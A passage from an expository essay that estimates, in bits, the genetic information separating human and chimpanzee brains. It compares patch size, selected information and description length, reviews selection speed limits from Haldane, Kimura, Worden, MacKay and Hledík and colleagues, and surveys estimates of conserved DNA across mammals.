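Counting unaligned DNA makes the two genomes look much more different than the size of a patch does. Yoo and colleagues report that gaps in their alignments affect 5 to 15 times as much DNA as substitutions do, but much of this DNA is repetitive, and repeats compress well. Some of the difference also depends on the compression method. Pratas and colleagues distinguish conditional compression, in which the program can refer to both the reference and the part of the new genome it has already processed, from relative compression, in which it can refer only to the reference. If a species has gained a stretch of new DNA and then copied it ten times, conditional compression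 encodes the stretch in full only once, while relative compression does so for every copy. A patch for the human genome should use conditional compression.

### How much did selection determine?

A patch records mutations that spread by luck in the same way as mutations that made their carriers more likely to survive. Most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees spread by luck, so the 23-megabyte patch consists mostly of such mutations. Selected information excludes them. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) describes selection as taking information from the environment and coding it into DNA.

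Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, define this precisely. Imagine that the same population evolves many times under the same conditions. Mutations arise at random and drift is partly a matter of luck, so the outcomes differ. Now imagine the same set of replays with selection switched off. The spread of outcomes without selection is the neutral distribution. Selected information measures how far selection moves the outcomes away from it:

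*D* = sum over all outcomes of *ψ* × log<sub>2</sub>(*ψ*/*φ*),

where *ψ* is the probability of an outcome with selection and *φ* its probability without. If selection makes no difference, every ratio is one, every logarithm is zero, and *D* is zero.

Suppose mutation alone would eventually make A, C, G and T equally likely at a single DNA site, at 25% each. If selection makes A certain, it is four times as likely as under mutation alone, and the site holds log<sub>2</sub>(4), or 2 bits. If selection produces A in 90% of replays, with the others equally likely, the site holds 1.37 bits. If selection raises the probability of A only to 40%, the site holds 0.08 bits, and knowing what selection favours is little help in predicting the letter.

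A fully specified site therefore holds 2 bits, so 10,000 of them hold 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kilobytes. That is about a tenth the size of the patch, mainly because a patch also has to include the locations of the changes.

Most sites hold less than 2 bits, often because several letters would work equally well, for instance where a change leaves the protein the same. Suppose one random DNA sequence in 1,000 would make a gene active enough, and selection ensures only that level of activity. Selection has then supplied log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), or about ten bits, whether the sequence has 50 letters or 500. Hledík and colleagues point out that biologists can now measure such proportions, because they have tested large collections of random sequences for their effect on gene activity in yeast and bacteria.

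Selection may also be too weak to control which variant a site ends up with. A site with two possible variants can hold at most one bit. If one variant gives a small advantage *s* in a population of *N* individuals, the site holds about *N*<sup>2</sup>*s*<sup>2</sup>/(2 ln 2) bits, as long as *Ns* is well below one and mutations are rare. If *Ns* is 0.1, this is about 0.007 bits.

The information in many such sites can still add up. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 sites. At each site, one of two variants raised the number of offspring by 1%, and selection acted on the number of favoured variants. With selection, the favoured variant at each site was present about 67% of the time instead of 50%, which amounts to only 0.088 bits per site. An individual therefore had about 670 favoured variants instead of about 500, a number that would almost never occur by chance.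 All 1,000 sites together held 88 bits, as much as 44 fully specified DNA letters. If the 10,000 brain-relevant sites were as weakly selected as these, they would hold 880 bits, or 110 bytes.

#### Population, genotype and phenotype

Selected information can be calculated for three kinds of outcome. At the population level, the outcome is how common each genotype is. At the genotype level, it is the DNA of one individual picked at random. At the phenotype level, it is a trait of that individual, such as height or the activity of a gene. Hledík and colleagues prove that the amount of selected information never increases from the population level to the genotype level to the phenotype level.

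Selection cannot accumulate more information in the phenotype than in the genotype, because it affects inherited traits by changing which genotypes are common. Suppose everyone has variant A of a gene because of selection, and only half would have it otherwise. That is one bit at the genotype level. If 80% of individuals with A are tall, and 20% of those with the other variant are, selection has raised the proportion of tall individuals from 50% to 80%. This is only 0.28 bits at the phenotype level, because the variant does not fully determine height. Selection may also have favoured A for another reason, such as disease resistance, which a calculation about height would not capture.

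The population level can hold more information than the genotype level because selection can change how much variation a population has. Suppose that without selection, everyone ends up with A in half the replays and nobody does in the other half. With selection, exactly half the individuals have A in every replay. A randomly chosen individual has A half the time in both cases, so the genotype level holds no information, but selection has made the population's outcome much more predictable.

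The total number of bits across DNA sites therefore sets an upper limit on how precisely selection could have shaped any brain trait. If selection put 20,000 bits into the relevant DNA, it cannot have put 30,000 bits into the design of the cortex.

#### Two bits compared with what?

The figure of 2 bits assumes that the neutral replays run long enough to make all four letters equally likely, but the time since the split from chimpanzees is much too short for that. Without selection, a letter would still be the ancestral one in more than 99% of replays and would have changed to one particular new letter in about one in 600.

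Hledík and colleagues allow the comparison to start from a known point, such as the ancestral genome. Measured from that genome, a change that selection made certain counts as log<sub>2</sub>(600), or about 9 bits, so 10,000 such changes amount to about 12 kilobytes. A site where selection only preserved the ancestral letter counts as less than a hundredth of a bit.

But selection probably didn't make 10,000 particular changes certain. If evolution were replayed, a different mutation might come first, or a change in a different enhancer might have the same result. Two bits per site is a reasonable convention, not a measurement. Brain-relevant differences that spread by chance also hold no selected information, so the total for 10,000 differences may be well below 2.5 kilobytes even if those favoured by selection hold 2 bits each.

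### How long is a description of the effect?

Suppose the main effect of 200 mutations is that cells in the embryonic brain divide one more time before becoming neurons. A biologist could describe this in a sentence, but the number of bits needed depends on what the reader already has. If the reader has a full program for growing an ape brain, with 1,000 adjustable settings that can each take one of eight new values, choosing the setting takes ten bits and choosing its value takes three. The description is then 13 bits long, while the patch for 200 scattered mutations would be about 5,400 bits.

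Hsu makes the same point about height with a simple model of polygenic traits, which are traits affected by many variants. In the model, 10,000 variants each lower the trait by the same small amount, and an average person has 1,000 of them. Someone with 900 is about three standard deviations above average, which is rare. Writing down "three standard deviations taller" takes only a few bits, but specifying which 100 of the 1,000 variants are missing takes about 460. The model is only an illustration, because the figure of 10,000 variants comes from an informal estimate in which the noise was larger than the signal.

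The simulation of 1,000 weakly selected sites gives all three measures for one case:

- Writing down which sites have the favoured variant in one individual takes about 910 bits.
- Selection supplied 88 of the 1,000 bits that the sites could hold.
- Writing down the value of the trait, a number from 0 to 1,000, takes at most ten bits.

A description of an effect is therefore often far shorter than a patch, but its length is much less well defined. *The Google Similarity Distance* explains that switching from one programming language to another changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed number of bits. That number hardly matters for a 23-megabyte patch, but it could be much larger than a 13-bit description. One could even design a language in which a single bit means "grow a human brain instead of an ape brain", with all the details built into the language. A short description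 is informative only if the language was chosen without the human brain in mind and the ape program already contains the setting that the description changes.

It is also unclear how many separate instructions the human changes amount to. If most of them adjust a few dozen settings, the description might take a few hundred bits. Cis changes at a few genes can alter many others, which fits that possibility. But in the fused human and chimpanzee cells, the two copies of 13,842 genes differed in activity. Recording only which copy is more active takes one bit per gene, or 1.7 kilobytes in total, if the directions have no pattern. The true description would leave out differences that don't affect the body.

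Anyone who had the ancestral genome and a perfect simulation of development could apply the list of genetic changes and see their effect. A description of the effect therefore never needs to be much longer than that list, apart from the fixed length of the simulation. But the changes can't always be worked out from a description of their effect, since a sentence describing a larger cortex doesn't tell you which DNA letters changed.

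### Genome size and conserved DNA

Two other figures sometimes appear in discussions of how much information makes a human brain, but neither measures how much the two species' genomes differ. One is the capacity of the complete human genome, about 775 megabytes for 3.1 billion letters, which is almost exactly the same as the chimpanzee's. The other is the small difference in length between the two genomes. In the versions that Pratas and colleagues used, the human genome was 103 million letters longer, mostly because parts of the chimpanzee genome were missing. The complete chimpanzee genome, at 3.14 billion letters, is slightly longer than the human one.

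The other figure is the conserved share of the genome, about 5%, which would be about 37 megabytes at 2 bits per letter. Conservation is evidence that a letter matters, but almost all of this sequence is the same in chimpanzees, so the figure doesn't measure how much the two genomes differ.

The conserved share of the genome does not limit the genome's total selected information. Hledík and colleagues note that less than 15% of human DNA is under detectable selection, and that this part probably holds less than 2 bits per letter. But the rest could hold a considerable amount in total, spread over many sites whose individual effects are too weak to detect.

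### The results together

| Measure | 1,000 differences | 10,000 differences | 100,000 differences | All 17.5 million substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch from the ancestral genome | 3 kB | 26 kB | 220 kB | 23 MB |
| Selected information, 2 bits per site | 250 bytes | 2.5 kB | 25 kB | Does not apply, since most spread by chance |
| Selected information, 0.088 bits per site | 11 bytes | 110 bytes | 1.1 kB | Does not apply |
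| Description of the effect | A few bytes to 3 kB | A few bytes to 26 kB | A few bytes to 220 kB | Unknown |

The patch is the right measure for questions about the DNA itself, such as how much editing it would take to turn one genome into the other. It is not a good estimate of how much selection achieved, because an accidental change takes as many bits to describe as an adaptive one. It is also a poor guide to how complicated the resulting change in the brain was.

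Selected information is the figure to compare with the amount of information natural selection could have added to the genome since the human and chimpanzee lineages split. The row with 2 bits per site is more useful for this comparison because it is a harder test of whether there was enough time. Neither row gives the space needed to store the differences, because storing them would also require recording their positions, and neither includes brain-relevant differences that spread by chance.

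The description of the effect comes closest to measuring how complicated the change in the brain was, but it is not a good basis for estimating how long the change took to evolve. A 13-bit instruction might need one mutation or several thousand, depending on how many DNA letters influence the setting it changes.

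## How much could natural selection have written since the split?

If selection fully specified all 10,000 brain-relevant differences, it supplied 20,000 bits in about 250,000 generations, or 0.08 bits per generation. Geneticists have argued since the 1950s about the most information selection can supply. Their limits for the human lineage since the split range from a few kilobytes to about 300 megabytes, mostly because they disagree about whether selection has to change genes more or less one at a time or can change thousands at once.

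### Haldane's cost of selection

J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of mathematical population genetics, published the first limit in 1957. Nelson (2015), in *Haldane’s Dilemma*, explains the reasoning. Suppose a mutation helps its carriers digest the only food available. For it to take over in a population of constant size, individuals without it must leave too few children to replace themselves, and the carriers' extra children must fill the gap. The number of children a species can have therefore limits how much of this replacement can happen.

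Haldane counted the deaths this requires, including failures to reproduce. Let *p* be the share of the population with the new version, *q* the share without it, and *s* the disadvantage of lacking it. In each generation selection removes a fraction *sq* of the population, while *p* rises by about *spq*. The deaths per unit of progress are therefore *sq*/*spq*, or 1/*p*, and *s* cancels out. Adding them up from the starting share *p*<sub>0</sub> to 100% gives a total cost of

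*C* = ln(1/*p*<sub>0</sub>),

measured in multiples of the population size. If one individual in 1,000 has the mutation at the start, the cost is 6.9, so a population of 1,000 pays 6,900 deaths. It pays the same number whether the advantage is 1% or 0.1%, but a weaker advantage spreads the deaths over more generations. This is the simplest case, with one copy of each gene per individual. With two copies and a carrier halfway between the two types, the cost doubles. It is far higher for a mutation that has no effect unless an individual has two copies.

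Haldane took 30 as the typical cost of a substitution and assumed that selection could remove 10% of a mammal population in each generation. Each substitution then uses up 300 generations of selective deaths, so selection could have fixed about 830 on the human lineage since the split. Nelson's figure is 3,333, because he allows 500,000 generations and apparently counts both lineages. He applies Haldane's dilemma to the two species by asking whether roughly 3,000 changes can explain all their adaptive differences. The limit for the human lineage is below even the low estimate of 1,000 brain-relevant differences, and it also has to cover adaptive changes to the immune system and the rest of the body. According to Nelson, the cost of selection was the main reason the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most substitutions spread by chance. If they do, the 14 or 15 million fixed substitutions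 on the human lineage don't conflict with Haldane's limit.

The doubtful step is adding up the reproductive losses from selection on different genes. Nelson defends it with an argument from the biologist George Williams. Suppose a favoured version is spreading at each of 10,000 genes, and lacking any one of them carries a 1% disadvantage. If the average individual lacks the favoured version at 1,000 genes, an individual with all the favoured versions would leave over 23,000 times as many offspring as the average, which no mammal can do.

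But nobody carries every favoured version. If people inherit 10,000 of them independently and one person in ten lacks each, the number lacking averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 30. The luckiest person in a population of 10,000 would lack about 890 and have about three times as many surviving children as the average person, which is possible for a mammal. One death can therefore count towards many substitutions at once, because the people who die tend to lack slightly more of the favoured versions than survivors do. Haldane's limit holds for genes that selection changes in turn, or when the deaths needed for each substitution add up.

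Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, converted this cost into bits. He measured the information in a genetic change by how improbable the change would have been by chance. Under drift alone, a version of a gene that one individual in 1,000 carries has a one-in-1,000 chance of taking over. If selection makes the takeover certain, selection supplies log<sub>2</sub>(1,000), or about 10 bits. The same substitution has a cost of 6.9, so selection supplies 1.44 bits per unit of cost, whatever the version's starting share.

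Kimura put the reproductive loss from natural selection at 0.199 per generation, which corresponds to 0.29 bits of genetic information. He derived the 0.199 from a theoretical principle about how populations minimise their losses, not from measurements. He estimated that animals had accumulated some 10<sup>8</sup> bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. Over 250,000 generations, the same rate gives about 9 kilobytes for the whole body.

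### Worden's limit

In 1995 Robert Worden argued that the limit is about one bit per generation and that sex does not raise it. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends the argument. He measures what he calls genetic information in the phenotype, which depends on how tightly the members of a species cluster in their observable traits. If half of one species has blue eyes and half has brown, and everyone in another species has blue eyes, the second species has one more bit. The same is true if body weight varies by 10 kilograms around the average in the first species and by 5 kilograms in the second, because the second species' weights spread over half the range. The total for a species is the sum over all its traits.

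The limit follows from counting survivors. Suppose each pair has *B* children, of whom two survive to reproduce. If selection alone decides which two, it keeps a fraction 2/*B* of the candidates, and choosing that fraction takes

log<sub>2</sub>(*B*/2) bits.

With four children per pair, selection can add at most one bit per generation. For example, it could make blue eyes universal in one generation, starting from half the population, if every brown-eyed child died. With 16 children per pair, the maximum is three bits. The real rate must be lower, because accidents cause many deaths regardless of genes and some selection only removes harmful mutations. Tyler objects in *No Speed Limit For Evolution* that selection also acts among sperm, so there are many more candidates than births. But the maximum grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a hundred times as many would add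 only 6.6 bits.

To show how slowly selection might work in practice, Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises the number of offspring by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at random is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in steps, say ten steps of four bits, each raising the number of offspring by 2%. About one individual in 16 has the first step by luck. With a 2% advantage, that share takes about 130 generations to reach half the population, and then the second step can start. Ten steps take about 1,300 generations, so the rate is about 0.03 bits per generation. This assumes that each step has to wait for the one before it. If each step were useful alone, all ten could spread during the same 130 generations, and the rate would be ten times higher.

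In *The Evolution of Language from Social Intelligence*, Worden applies the limit to the human brain. He allows the brain 0.1 bits per generation over the 350,000 generations of 20 years since the split, which comes to 35,000 bits, and rounds this up to 5 kilobytes. With 250,000 generations and one bit in each, the limit is 31 kilobytes for the whole body and a tenth of that, about 3 kilobytes, for the brain. In a later paper, *The evolution of language by sexual selection*, Worden allows a few kilobytes since language began.

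The one-tenth share is an assumption that Worden introduced in 2022 as an illustration. Nobody has measured what share of selection acted on the brain, and if it was a third, the limit would be 10 kilobytes. With a limit of 3 kilobytes, selection could have specified all 10,000 differences in the middle estimate, which take 2.5 kilobytes at 2 bits each, but little more. It could not have specified the 25 kilobytes in the high estimate, so most of those differences would have had to spread by chance.

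But Worden's measure differs from selected information. It rises when a trait varies less, and it doesn't depend on the trait's average. If selection tripled the size of the brain while the spread of sizes stayed the same, his measure, the genetic information in the phenotype, would not change. Selected information would rise a great deal, because a brain that large would be very unlikely without selection. A limit on his measure therefore doesn't limit how far selection could move the human brain from its starting point.

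Worden says his mathematics was not rigorous. He derived the limit easily for a species that reproduces without sex, and spent most of the 1995 paper arguing that it still holds for sexual reproduction and divided populations.

### MacKay's reply

David MacKay, a Cambridge physicist, disputed this in 1999 and again in his 2003 textbook on information theory. In his model, a genome is a string of *G* bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and the fitter half survives to reproduce.

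If *G* = 10,000 and the genomes start out random, the average individual has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. The fitter half averages about 5,040, and so do their children. Recombination gives each child a new mixture of its parents' DNA, which restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain almost as much. Both the standard deviation and the gain are proportional to the square root of *G*. Without recombination, copies of the best genomes soon fill the population. Further gains then depend on new mutations and fall to roughly one bit per generation.

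A gain of 40 good bits across 10,000 sites adds only about 0.46 bits of selected information, because it raises the chance of a good bit at each site from 50% to just 50.4%. But for small shifts, the information grows with the square of the shift from 50%. If selection continues, it makes nearly all the bits good within about 250 generations, an average gain of about 40 bits of information per generation, so MacKay's result also holds for selected information.

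Worden first replies that MacKay never defined the information he was counting, since only a privileged observer could tell good bits from bad ones. The later definition of selected information removes this objection, and Hledík and colleagues note that this definition agrees with MacKay's measure in important special cases.

Worden also points out that the model has only *G* + 1 levels of fitness, so if each level corresponds to one kind of body, the genome encodes about log<sub>2</sub>(*G*) bits about the body. That is correct, but it measures how many bits are needed to describe the result. Selection can supply many more bits than that, as it did in the simulation of 1,000 weakly selected sites.

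His main objection is that fitness does not add up in this way. A protein folds correctly or fails to, so each letter can't improve the folding a little regardless of the others. Every enzyme in a chain of chemical reactions has to work, and many parts of an eye or a brain have to fit together. Fitness is therefore more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero.

MacKay's result changes little if the effects of favoured variants multiply instead of adding. If each one multiplies the number of offspring by 1.01, selection still acts on the number of favoured variants. Hledík's simulation uses multiplicative fitness of this kind. Factors of zero are a more serious problem, because a new protein or a new kind of cell may need several changes before any of them is useful. MacKay assumed only that many small changes are available near the current genome and that their effects roughly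 add. These assumptions fit adjustments to a brain that already works, such as a slightly longer period of cell division. Even Nelson, who defends Haldane's limit, thinks that most inherited variation in mammals' fitness comes from largely independent genetic differences.

MacKay's model is also unrealistic in assuming that selection ranks every individual perfectly and always removes the worst. It starts with a good version of every bit already common, whereas most real DNA letters are the same in nearly everyone, so a good alternative has to arise by mutation. Worden calculates that at MacKay's rate, a genome with 10<sup>8</sup> bits of information would gain 10<sup>4</sup> bits per generation. Over 250,000 generations, that would be about 300 megabytes, or 40% of what the whole genome can hold. The human lineage has had only about 17.5 million substitutions, which hold 4.4 megabytes at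 2 bits each, so a rate close to MacKay's cannot have lasted.

MacKay showed that a sexually reproducing population can gain more than about one bit of information per generation, so that limit is not a general law. Worden is right that MacKay's model does not give a realistic rate for any living species.

### How much information can selection maintain?

Selection also has to protect what is already in the genome from mutation. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) tried to turn this into a limit on the whole human genome. He assumed that each harmful mutation, however mild, must eventually cause one death, because a milder one spreads to more people before anyone dies of it. He took Worden's figure of about one bit of selection per generation for mammals, and a rate of one copying error per 10<sup>8</sup> letters. On these assumptions,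 selection could protect about 10<sup>8</sup> letters, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then tested the argument with a short program that simulated a sexually reproducing population in which each pair had four children and the better half survived. The results did not match his calculation. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At one error per 10<sup>8</sup> letters, a population could support far more information than the whole genome can hold. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still believed that species gain about one bit per generation, because this seemed to fit the observed pace of evolution. Nobody has measured that pace in bits.

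The argument had the same flaw as Haldane's calculation. One death can remove more than one mutation's share of the damage, according to a summary on LessWrong, the forum that now hosts the discussion. If the average individual has 10,000 harmful mutations, the number varies by about 100 between individuals, so killing the worse half lowers the average by about 100 mutations in one generation, not by one. The conserved part of the genome, about 150 million letters, would also have been 50% over the limit, but the limit was too approximate for this to be strong evidence against it.

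A commenter on the original post objected that a small number of selected bits can leave many useful letters in the genome. Yudkowsky agreed that the limit on the rate does not apply to letters. When a gene is duplicated and the copy gains a new function, thousands of letters start to matter after selection has favoured a few changes.

Watkins's *Selective Breeding Analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008) explains why the two answers differ so much. He imagines Alice, a geneticist in prison, who sends a message to her colleague Bob by breeding fruit flies. She can't edit their DNA, so she encodes the message by choosing which flies breed. She releases them on an agreed day, and Bob catches one and decodes the message from its genome. The longest message she can reliably send is the most information that selection can maintain in a genome against mutation.

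With short genomes, Alice can keep all her flies nearly identical, and the message is at most about 0.69/*u* bits, where *u* is the chance that mutation changes a given site. With very long genomes and sex, selection determines each site only weakly, but the total is about 0.11/*u*<sup>2</sup> bits. If *u* is one in 1,000, these come to about 690 and 115,000 bits. To reach the larger total, Alice needs far more than 40,000 sites and more than about 250 flies. Without sex, the limit is close to 0.69/*u* and grows only with the logarithm of the population size.

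Watkins assumed that a child can inherit each site independently from either parent, which exaggerates the effect of sex. He also did not know whether evolution tends to produce genomes that spread information so thinly. But his result removes the theoretical reason to expect mutation alone to limit the useful part of the human genome to 25 megabytes.

### The general bound

The earlier limits each depend on a particular model of how genes affect fitness. Hledík and colleagues proved one in 2022 that holds with or without sex, whether or not the effects of genes add up. The proof treats each generation as a series of draws:

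1. Nature fills the next generation by drawing parents from the present one. Without selection, the chance of drawing a particular genotype is its share of the population, *x*. With selection it is *x* times *w*, where *w* is the genotype's relative fitness, its expected number of offspring divided by the average.
2. The distance in bits between these two sets of chances is the cost of selection: *C* = sum over all genotypes of *x* × *w* × log<sub>2</sub>(*w*).
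3. There are *kN* draws in each generation, where *N* is the population size. If each child has one parent, *k* is 1. If it has two, and selection affects the choice of both, *k* is 2.
4. The draws together can move the next generation by at most *kN* × *C* bits from where chance would have taken it. Selected information therefore can't grow by more than this in one generation.

For example, suppose half the population has 10% more surviving offspring than average and the other half 10% fewer. This selection amounts to 0.5 × 1.1 × log<sub>2</sub>(1.1) + 0.5 × 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.9), or 0.0072 bits. When selection is weak, the variance of relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2 gives nearly the same result, here 0.01/1.386.

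This bound differs from Kimura's and Worden's by the factor *N*, but a population rarely gets the full benefit of it. Suppose one individual in a population of 100 has a new mutation. By chance alone the mutation would take over with probability 1/100, so making it certain supplies log<sub>2</sub>(100), or 6.6 bits. The fastest way to make it certain is to let only the carrier reproduce. The cost is then also 6.6, so selection supplies one bit per unit of cost, while the bound would allow 100 times as much. Selection determined all 100 draws, although the outcome depended only on which version won in the end, so nearly all of the cost came from making the takeover fast.

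If the mutation instead raises the number of offspring by only 0.1%, its chance of taking over rises from 1% to about 1.1%. The gain is about 0.00007 bits, but the total cost is a hundred times less, about 0.0000007. The mutation still rises and falls mostly by luck, and about as fast as it would without selection, so the cost comes only from the slight change in its odds of taking over. This is why weak selection can add up to *N* bits per unit of cost. Each such mutation adds so little that a large gain requires a great many of them.

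According to Hledík and colleagues, earlier limits were stricter because they left out chance. In a model where the fitter version of a gene always wins, selection cannot change the odds. By the end of his career, Kimura had also reached a limit that grows with the population. His *Limitations of Darwinian Selection in a Finite Population* (1995) limits the number of genes at which favoured mutations can evolve simultaneously to −(*N*/2) × ln(1 − *L*), where *N* is the effective population size and *L* is the total cost the species can bear. For a population of 10,000 and a cost of 10%, that is about 530 genes.

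In *Limits on the evolutionary rates of biological traits*, García-Pintos (2024) shows that selection alone can't change a trait's average in one generation by more than the standard deviation of the trait times that of relative fitness. If both standard deviations were 10%, children fully inherited brain size, and fitness depended on nothing else, the average brain could grow by 1% per generation and triple in about 110 generations. The real increase took a large part of 250,000 generations. So selection had far more than enough time to enlarge the brain, and the limit on bits matters only for more detailed changes.

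### A worked case for the human lineage

The figures in the rest of this section are calculated from the general bound with assumed inputs and are not published estimates. The calculation uses *k* = 2 and an effective population size of 10,000, a common estimate for human ancestors. It also assumes a variance in relative fitness of 0.01, which means that people's genes typically make their expected number of surviving children 10% higher or lower than average. Differences due to luck don't count towards this variance. The bound is then 20,000 × 0.0072, or about 144 bits per generation. Over 250,000 generations, it comes to 36 million bits, or 4.5 megabytes.

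The result is proportional to the variance, which nobody knows for our ancestors. A variance of 0.001 would give 450 kilobytes. In one example, Hledík and colleagues use a higher cost of 0.03 and find that selection could in theory write 10% of the human genome in a million generations, though they say this is unlikely to have happened. (They pair this cost with a variance of 0.018, but their formula gives about 0.042 for it.)

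How much of the 4.5 megabytes natural selection could have written depends on how strongly it favours each mutation. As a mutation with advantage *s* spreads, its share *p* rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation, and it adds *s*<sup>2</sup>*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance in fitness. Over its whole rise, it therefore uses a total variance of *s*. If 0.01 of variance is available in each generation, one mutation with a 1% advantage can finish spreading per generation, or about ten with a 0.1% advantage. The table uses *k* = 1, which halves the ceiling, and assumes that the mutations don't interfere with each other.

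| Advantage of each favoured mutation | Successful mutations per generation | Bits per generation | Total since the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 30 kB |
| 1% | 1 | 6 | 190 kB |
| 0.1% | 10 | 31 | 970 kB |
| Well below 0.01% | Mostly luck, so not a useful count | Up to 72 | Up to 2.3 MB |

The first row almost exactly matches Worden's limit for the whole body. The agreement is partly a coincidence, since it depends on the assumed variance, but it shows that a limit like his is about right when selection acts on a few strongly favoured mutations at a time. One success per generation at a 1% advantage is already 300 times Haldane's rate.

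The supply of beneficial mutations also limits selection. At one error per 10<sup>8</sup> letters, each child has about 60 new mutations, so a population of 10,000 gets about 600,000 per generation. Only about one in 50 mutations with a 1% advantage spreads to the whole population, because most disappear by chance while they are rare. One success per generation therefore requires about 50 such mutations, or one in every 12,000 new mutations. The third row requires about one new mutation in 110 to have a 0.1% advantage. That seems far too many if 5% of the genome is conserved and most changes there do harm.

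The number of fixed substitutions is also evidence against the lower rows. Ten successes per generation would add up to about 2.6 million favoured substitutions, nearly a fifth of all those fixed on the human lineage. The full bound is 4.5 megabytes, but all 14 or 15 million fixed substitutions could hold only 3.6 megabytes at 2 bits each. Some of the selected information could be in sites that still vary among people, but the bound is clearly too high to be a useful estimate of how much selection contributed.

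Several other things lower the real figure. In the simulations by Hledík and colleagues, a population that has stopped adapting still needs selection in every generation to keep the genetic information it has. Selection can also change direction, for example when the climate changes, and reverse earlier changes. A favoured mutation may also sit close to a harmful one and be inherited with it.

Worden's estimate of a few kilobytes is therefore not a proven maximum. If a tenth of the general bound went to the brain, the ceiling would be 450 kilobytes, about 150 times the 3 kilobytes from his method. The 10,000 differences of the middle estimate need 0.08 bits per generation, and the 100,000 of the high estimate need 0.8, both far below the general bound of 144. Measured from the ancestral genome, at about 9 bits per change, the high estimate needs 3.6 bits per generation, which would exceed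 Worden's limit but not the general one.

A few kilobytes may still be roughly the right size, for a different reason. Estimates of how many changes selection favoured in human proteins go up to about 10,000, and the human accelerated regions may add between 1,300 and several thousand. If the total is 15,000 and each favoured change supplies about 6 bits (second row of the table), selection added about 11 kilobytes for the whole body. This leaves out nearly all regulatory DNA outside the accelerated regions, where favoured changes are hardest to detect, so the true total could be several times higher without conflicting with any proven limit.

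## How much of the brain's design was already in place?

Since the human lineage split from chimpanzees, selection has added to a working ape brain, the product of more than 500 million years of animal evolution. Nobody can directly measure how much genetic information that brain required. The closest estimate comes from the amount of DNA that selection has conserved across mammals, which gives an upper limit of about 80 megabytes for the whole body.

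### Conserved DNA

*Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals* (Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues, 2023), part of the Zoonomia project, scored each letter of the human genome by how little it varied across 240 species. It compared these scores with those of ancestral repeats, old copies of mobile elements that mostly do nothing. Many more letters had high scores than would be expected if the whole genome varied as freely as the repeats. The excess was at least 332 million letters, or 10.7% of the human genome. At 2 bits each, those letters hold 83 megabytes.

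Earlier estimates of about 5% used similar methods but far fewer species, so they could not detect weaker constraint. If the higher share is right, the human lineage may have up to twice the 300,000 to 700,000 substitutions in conserved DNA estimated from the lower share. The middle estimate of brain-relevant differences could then double to about 20,000, which is well within that estimate's tenfold uncertainty.

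The 332 million is a statistical estimate of the total. Christmas and colleagues could identify only 101 million individual conserved letters with reasonable confidence, allowing for about 5% false positives. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, notes that the method did not account for differences in mutation rate between large regions of the genome, so a slowly mutating region could look conserved.

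*8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (Rands, Meader and colleagues, 2014) uses indels instead of substitutions. In DNA with no function, indels fall more or less at random, so long stretches without one are rare. Real genomes have more of these stretches than chance predicts, and the excess shows how much DNA selection protects from indels. The paper estimates that selection preserves 8.2% of the human genome today, but that only 2.2% has remained under selection in both the human and mouse lineages since they separated. Among primates alone, *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* finds 157 million letters in conserved stretches.

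| Estimate | Letters | Share of the genome | Size at 2 bits a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas and colleagues, total across mammals | 332 million | 10.7% | 83 MB |
| Rands and colleagues, under selection today | 253 million | 8.2% | 63 MB |
| Conserved stretches across primates | 157 million | 5.1% | 39 MB |
| Christmas and colleagues, individual letters | 101 million | 3.3% | 25 MB |
| Rands and colleagues, kept in both human and mouse | 69 million | 2.2% | 17 MB |

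The gap between 8.2% and 2.2% arises because stretches of DNA gain and lose functions over time. Rands and colleagues estimate that half of the useful DNA outside protein-coding sequence turns over in about 127 million years, compared with about 1.3 billion years for protein-coding DNA. Much of the 83 megabytes is therefore far younger than the vertebrate brain.

Humans still recognisably share only a small remnant of regulatory DNA with fish. In 2005 Greg Elgar's group compared the human and pufferfish genomes and found about 1,400 closely matching stretches outside the genes, mostly near genes that control development. At roughly 200 letters each, they hold about 70 kilobytes. Most of those the group tested in zebrafish embryos worked as enhancers. Within mammals, Christmas and colleagues found 4,552 ultraconserved elements, which are almost identical in all the species. Some of the strongest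 constraint is on the *HOX* genes, which lay out the body from head to tail, and on genes for Wnt signalling, the system through which HARE5 affects the cortex. *The Predictable Network Topology of Evolutionary Genomic Constraint* cites evidence that the slow-changing regions of mammal and bird genomes correspond.

An enhancer can also keep its function after its sequence has changed too much to be recognized, because the proteins that attach to it need only short matching sites. So the 70 kilobytes is a minimum estimate of the shared regulatory DNA.

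#### The brain's part

Nobody has measured how much of the 83 megabytes concerns the brain. Some of the most conserved genes process RNA in every cell, and Wnt signalling helps to build many organs, so the DNA involved can't be divided between the brain and the rest of the body. Half of the 101 million individually conserved letters have no known function in the ENCODE catalogue, so biologists can't assign them to any organ.

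The figure of 2 bits is also too high for many letters. Christmas and colleagues found detectable constraint at 74% of the positions in genes where any change would alter the amino acid, and at 18.5% of those where no change would. Many positions lie between these extremes, because some substitutions are harmful and others are not. However, the ceiling leaves out sites where selection is too weak to detect, and together these could hold a significant amount of information. The brain's share would be about 8 megabytes if it were a tenth and about 40 if it were half, but both fractions are guesses.

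### What the common ancestor inherited

Comparing the brains of living species gives more direct evidence of how brains evolved than DNA does. Lampreys are jawless fish whose lineage separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. If lampreys and mammals share a feature that didn't evolve twice, their common ancestor had it too.

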